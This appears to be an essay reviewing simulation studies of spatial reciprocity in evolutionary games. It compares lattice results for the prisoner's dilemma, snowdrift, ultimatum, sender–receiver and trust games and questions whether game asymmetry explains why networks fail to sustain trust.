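The idea that a lattice can protect cooperators goes back to a 1992 study by Martin Nowak and Robert May. Their players sat on a square lattice and played the prisoner's dilemma. In the most closely studied version, each player played against its eight nearest neighbours and itself. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector who met a cooperator earned b, and all other payoffs were 0. After each round, every player simultaneously copied the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. These rules are deterministic, so the outcome depends only on the starting pattern and the payoffs, as Nowak explains in his textbook *Evolutionary Dynamics* (2006).

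When b is between 9/5 and 2, each strategy gains ground in some places. A cooperator on a straight border earns 6, more than the 3b that the defector opposite earns, so cooperators advance there. But a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 5b, more than the 9 that a cooperator earns in the middle of a cluster, so defectors advance along irregular borders. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, note that cooperation disappeared in this range when other researchers added chance to the model.

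Szabó and Tőke used the Fermi rule on lattices with 200 to 1,000 players on a side. With four neighbours, cooperators survived up to b = 1.85 at K = 0.1 and up to b = 1.66 at K = 0.5. This is a wide range, but each player still played against itself, which rewards cooperation by giving a cooperator an extra point every round and a defector nothing.

In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005) left out self-play. On the square lattice, the highest b at which cooperators survived peaked at a noise of about K = 0.32 and fell to 1, where there is no temptation to defect, as the noise approached zero or grew without limit. The range is similarly narrow in the donation game at K = 0.1, where Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators survive only if the cost is at most 2.11% of the benefit. This corresponds to b = 1.02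 if mutual cooperation again counts as 1. In the same units, the contest between TR and NB players at u = 3 has b = 1.5, and a trusting player who meets an NB player also loses 0.5.

The shape of the lattice also matters. Szabó and colleagues found that cooperators did much better at low noise on the Kagome lattice, where each player has four neighbours and the links form triangles joined at their corners. Cooperators there survived up to b = 1.5 as the noise approached zero, and this limit fell as the noise increased. Preliminary results for the triangular lattice showed the same pattern, but on the hexagonal lattice, as on the square one, cooperators died out as the noise approached zero.

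The triangular lattice should therefore be the most favourable of the three in the trust study if noise is low. Trust died out there too, but cooperators with the same payoffs would probably have died out as well, so the result doesn't clearly show that trust differs from cooperation. Even without the extra loss of 0.5, b = 1.5 is already the limit on the Kagome lattice. The random roles also add noise, which hurts cooperators on lattices of this kind.

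Changing the copying rule can greatly widen the range of b over which cooperators survive. In *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) show cooperators and defectors coexisting at b = 1.7 on a 100 × 100 lattice with death-birth updating instead of the Fermi rule. They also list the assumptions behind the exact theory, including weak selection and simple models, and conclude that no universal theory explains cooperation. Spatial reciprocity has always depended on the payoffs, the network and the copying rule, so its failure in one more game is not much evidence against it.

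### When having similar neighbours is a disadvantage

Copying makes neighbours alike whatever game they play. Suppose that a share f of the players hold some strategy, on a large network without triangles where everyone has k neighbours. Under weak selection, according to Wang, Li and Szolnoki, the chance that a neighbour of one of these players also holds the strategy is

$$f+\frac{1-f}{k-1}$$

With four neighbours and f = 50%, this is 67%. The formula contains no payoffs, so it applies equally to betrayers and cooperators. A strategy benefits from this likeness only if players who use it do well against each other.

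In the snowdrift game, they may not. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and both get home if at least one shovels. Getting home is worth b to each driver. Shovelling costs c, which is less than b, and the drivers split it if both shovel. A driver therefore does best to shovel if the other won't and to stay in the car if the other will. The game is symmetric because both drivers have the same choices and payoffs.

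In a well-mixed population, the two strategies coexist, and the share of players who shovel settles at

$$\frac{b-c}{b-c/2}$$

At c = 0.8b, a third of the players shovel. Shovelling can spread from a single player, who earns 0.2b per game while nearly everyone else earns nothing. On a square lattice, a lone shoveller earns 0.8b from its four games, but each of its neighbours earns b from its work. The neighbours therefore have little reason to copy the shoveller, and the shoveller is likely to copy them. Two shovellers side by side earn 1.2b each, so shovelling can still spread from a small group, but being rare is no longer an advantage.

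Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game and can even eliminate it. Interactive simulations in Hauert's *Cooperation in structured populations* (2004) show the contrast with the prisoner's dilemma. Pictures in Science News' *Generous Players* show that cooperators on the lattice form clusters in the prisoner's dilemma but thin tendrils in the snowdrift game, and these tendrils leave them exposed to defectors.

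The snowdrift game is symmetric, but networks often fail to promote cooperation in it, because each player earns more by doing the opposite of what its partner does. Symmetry alone therefore does not explain why networks help in other games.

### Fair offers in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is asymmetric, like the trust game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Kumar and colleagues cite Page, Nowak and Sigmund's *The spatial ultimatum game* (2000) as evidence that spatial structure favours fairness. In that study, selection led to very low offers without spatial structure and to much fairer ones with it. Every player took both roles, so a strategy consisted of an offer and the lowest offer the player would accept.

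Simple arithmetic shows why a lattice can help here. Suppose that fair players offer 0.4 of a sum of 1 and reject anything lower, while stingy players offer 0.1 and accept anything from 0.1 upwards. If each pair plays once in each role, the payoffs are:

| Own strategy | Partner is fair | Partner is stingy |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 | 0.6 |
| Stingy | 0.4 | 1 |

Each strategy does best against itself. In a well-mixed population, fair players earn more only if they make up over 40% of the population, so a few of them can't spread. At a straight border on the square lattice, a fair player has three fair neighbours and one stingy one. It earns 3.6, while the stingy player opposite earns 3.4, so the fair cluster tends to advance. By the same calculation for other offers, the fairer side wins at a straight border if it offers less than half, and also at the corners of a cluster if it offers less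 than a third.

In the ultimatum game, a higher offer only moves money from one player to the other, just as a trustee's return does in the trust game. Fairness can still spread because responders reject low offers, which costs stingy players money when they meet fair ones. In the trust game, the player who risks being cheated moves first and cannot respond, so a trustee who betrays a trusting player keeps the whole gain.

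Fair clusters are also vulnerable to drift. A player who offers 0.4 but accepts anything earns as much as the others inside the cluster, so such players can become more common by chance. Stingy players can then exploit them at the border. But the ultimatum game shows that a network can help even when a game has two different roles and the returns or offers create no wealth.

### Honesty in the sender–receiver game

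*Lying on networks* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2020) is the closest comparison with the trust study, because the methods are very similar and two of the three researchers worked on both. In its game, a sender privately rolls a die and tells a receiver the result, truthfully or not. The receiver then guesses the result, either believing the message or picking one of the other five numbers. Both players get 0 if the guess is correct, and each gets a fixed gain or loss if it is wrong. Lies can therefore benefit the sender, the receiver, both or neither.

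As in the trust study, every player took both roles at random, played four games and copied others by the Fermi rule at K = 0.1. The four strategies again combined a choice in each role: to lie or tell the truth as sender, and to believe or doubt as receiver. Capraro and colleagues placed 500 players on a ring where each had four neighbours. They then added each missing link with a small probability, which turned the ring into a small-world network, where a few links connect distant players. The two probabilities they studied most closely added about 31 and 124 links to the ring's 1,000.

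They followed three kinds of lie in detail:

| Effect of a successful lie | Well-mixed population | Ring and small-world networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sender gains 0.2, receiver loses 1 | Honest believers die out | Honest believers reach about 10%, and nearly 20% on one network |
| Sender loses 1, receiver gains 0.3 | Honest believers die out | Honest believers reach about 8% on the ring and 20% on small-world networks |
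| Sender gains 0.6, receiver gains 0.4 | Lying believers reach just under 80% | Lying believers reach nearly 100% |

In the first two cases, a successful lie reduces the pair's combined payoff, and honest believers do better among themselves than holders of any other strategy. In the third case, lying raises the combined payoff, and lying believers do as well among themselves as anyone can. In all three, the networks helped a strategy whose holders do well together. But in the first case, the share of lying believers also more than doubled, from about 15%, although they earn less among themselves than liars who doubt.

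The percentages are averages over many runs. Capraro and colleagues examined the final patterns on the networks and found that every run had ended with a single strategy. A share of 10% therefore means that honest believers took over in about one run in ten, not that they coexisted with liars. In the trust study, trusting players never won on the lattices.

It is also unclear whether players in the study by Capraro and colleagues copied only their neighbours. As described, a player compares itself with someone drawn from the whole population, whereas in the trust study the two must be neighbours. If players copied strangers, neighbours would hardly become more alike, and clustering could not explain the results. The description may omit the restriction to neighbours, since it is hard to see how the network could otherwise have made so much difference.

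Capraro and colleagues treat the sender–receiver game as "a symmetrical two-player game" because each player acts as both sender and receiver. In the simulations of Kumar and colleagues, each player likewise acts as both trustor and trustee. By the same reasoning, their trust game is also symmetric, so asymmetry can't explain why trust fails to evolve in it.

### Cooperation between two groups

Another way to test how much asymmetry matters is to split players into two groups but keep the game symmetric. Hauert and Szabó did this on the chessboard lattice later used to study trust, with players on both colours playing the same donation game.

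Hauert and Szabó explain that in their model, which places two groups on separate lattices, imitation always makes neighbours within a group alike, but only payoffs can make members of one group resemble or differ from their partners in the other. Cooperators on one lattice sit almost exactly opposite cooperators on the other when the cost of cooperating is close to the highest level at which cooperators survive, but they mostly face defectors when the cost is much lower.

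On the chessboard, with K = 0.5, Hauert and Szabó found three thresholds:

| Cost as a share of the benefit | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Above 4.06% | Cooperators die out on both colours |
| 0.74% to 4.06% | Cooperators are equally common on both colours |
| 0.18% to 0.74% | Cooperators are more common on one colour than on the other |
| Below 0.18% | Usually one colour ends with only cooperators and the other with only defectors |

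The benefit therefore has to be about 25 times the cost for cooperators to survive. Yet Wang and colleagues found lasting trust on the same kind of lattice with a multiplier of only 3. (They used K = 0.1 with payoffs averaged over four partners, which is the same as K = 0.4 with summed payoffs. The noise is therefore similar, although the payoffs in the trust game are larger.)

Trust probably does better because what players give up by trusting or being trustworthy depends on their partners. In the donation game, a cooperator gives up the same amount whatever its partners do. In the trust game, a trustor whose partners are all trustworthy gains by trusting if r is above 1/u. A trustee always loses by returning money that trustors have sent, but gives up nothing by being trustworthy if its partners are all cautious. The difference between the roles can therefore help trust once the roles are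 separate.

The donation game has a cycle similar to the one of betrayal, caution and renewed trust on the trust chessboard. One-sided cooperation invades areas where both groups cooperate, mutual defection invades areas of one-sided cooperation, and mutual cooperation invades areas of mutual defection.

Separating the groups does not always make cooperation harder, either. The snowdrift game has stable outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Hauert and Szabó point out that when players copy their neighbors on a single lattice, these outcomes can't occur throughout the population, because copying makes partners alike. Two separate groups can produce them, with one group cooperating and the other defecting.

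### Whether asymmetry explains the difference

If asymmetry were the reason that networks fail to help trust, the symmetric games should benefit from networks and the asymmetric ones should not. The results do not divide that way:

| Game | Is the game symmetric? | Who takes which role | Effect of a lattice or other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No separate roles | Helps cooperation, but often only in a narrow range |
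| Snowdrift | Yes | No separate roles | Often reduces cooperation |
| Ultimatum | No | Everyone takes both | Makes offers fairer |
| Sender–receiver | No | Everyone takes both | Can help honesty when lies are costly overall |
| Trust, u = 3 | No | Everyone takes both | Does not save trust on lattices |
| Trust, u = 3 | No | Separate trustors and trustees | Saves trust at moderate returns |

Kumar and colleagues also argue that trust differs from the prisoner's dilemma "more crucially" in the evolutionary patterns it generates. But asymmetry is supposed to explain those patterns, so they can't also be evidence for the explanation.

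A narrower form of their claim has more support. The trust game is unusual in that only the trustor's choice creates wealth and the trustor also can't respond to betrayal. When everyone takes both roles, two TR players therefore earn no more together than two TB players. But fair players in the ultimatum game and honest believers facing costly lies do have an advantage when they meet their own kind.

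This explains the failure of trustworthiness on these lattices better than the failure of trust. Trusting players gain from having trusting neighbours, but at u = 3 the benefit of trust is only three times its cost. Cooperators in the donation game also die out at that ratio on a square lattice with the Fermi rule. So the failure of trust at u = 3 gives little reason to think that spatial reciprocity works differently for trust.

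The order of moves also seems to matter more than asymmetry itself. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, trust survived at u = 3 when trustors could respond to betrayal in later rounds, even though the game was still asymmetric.
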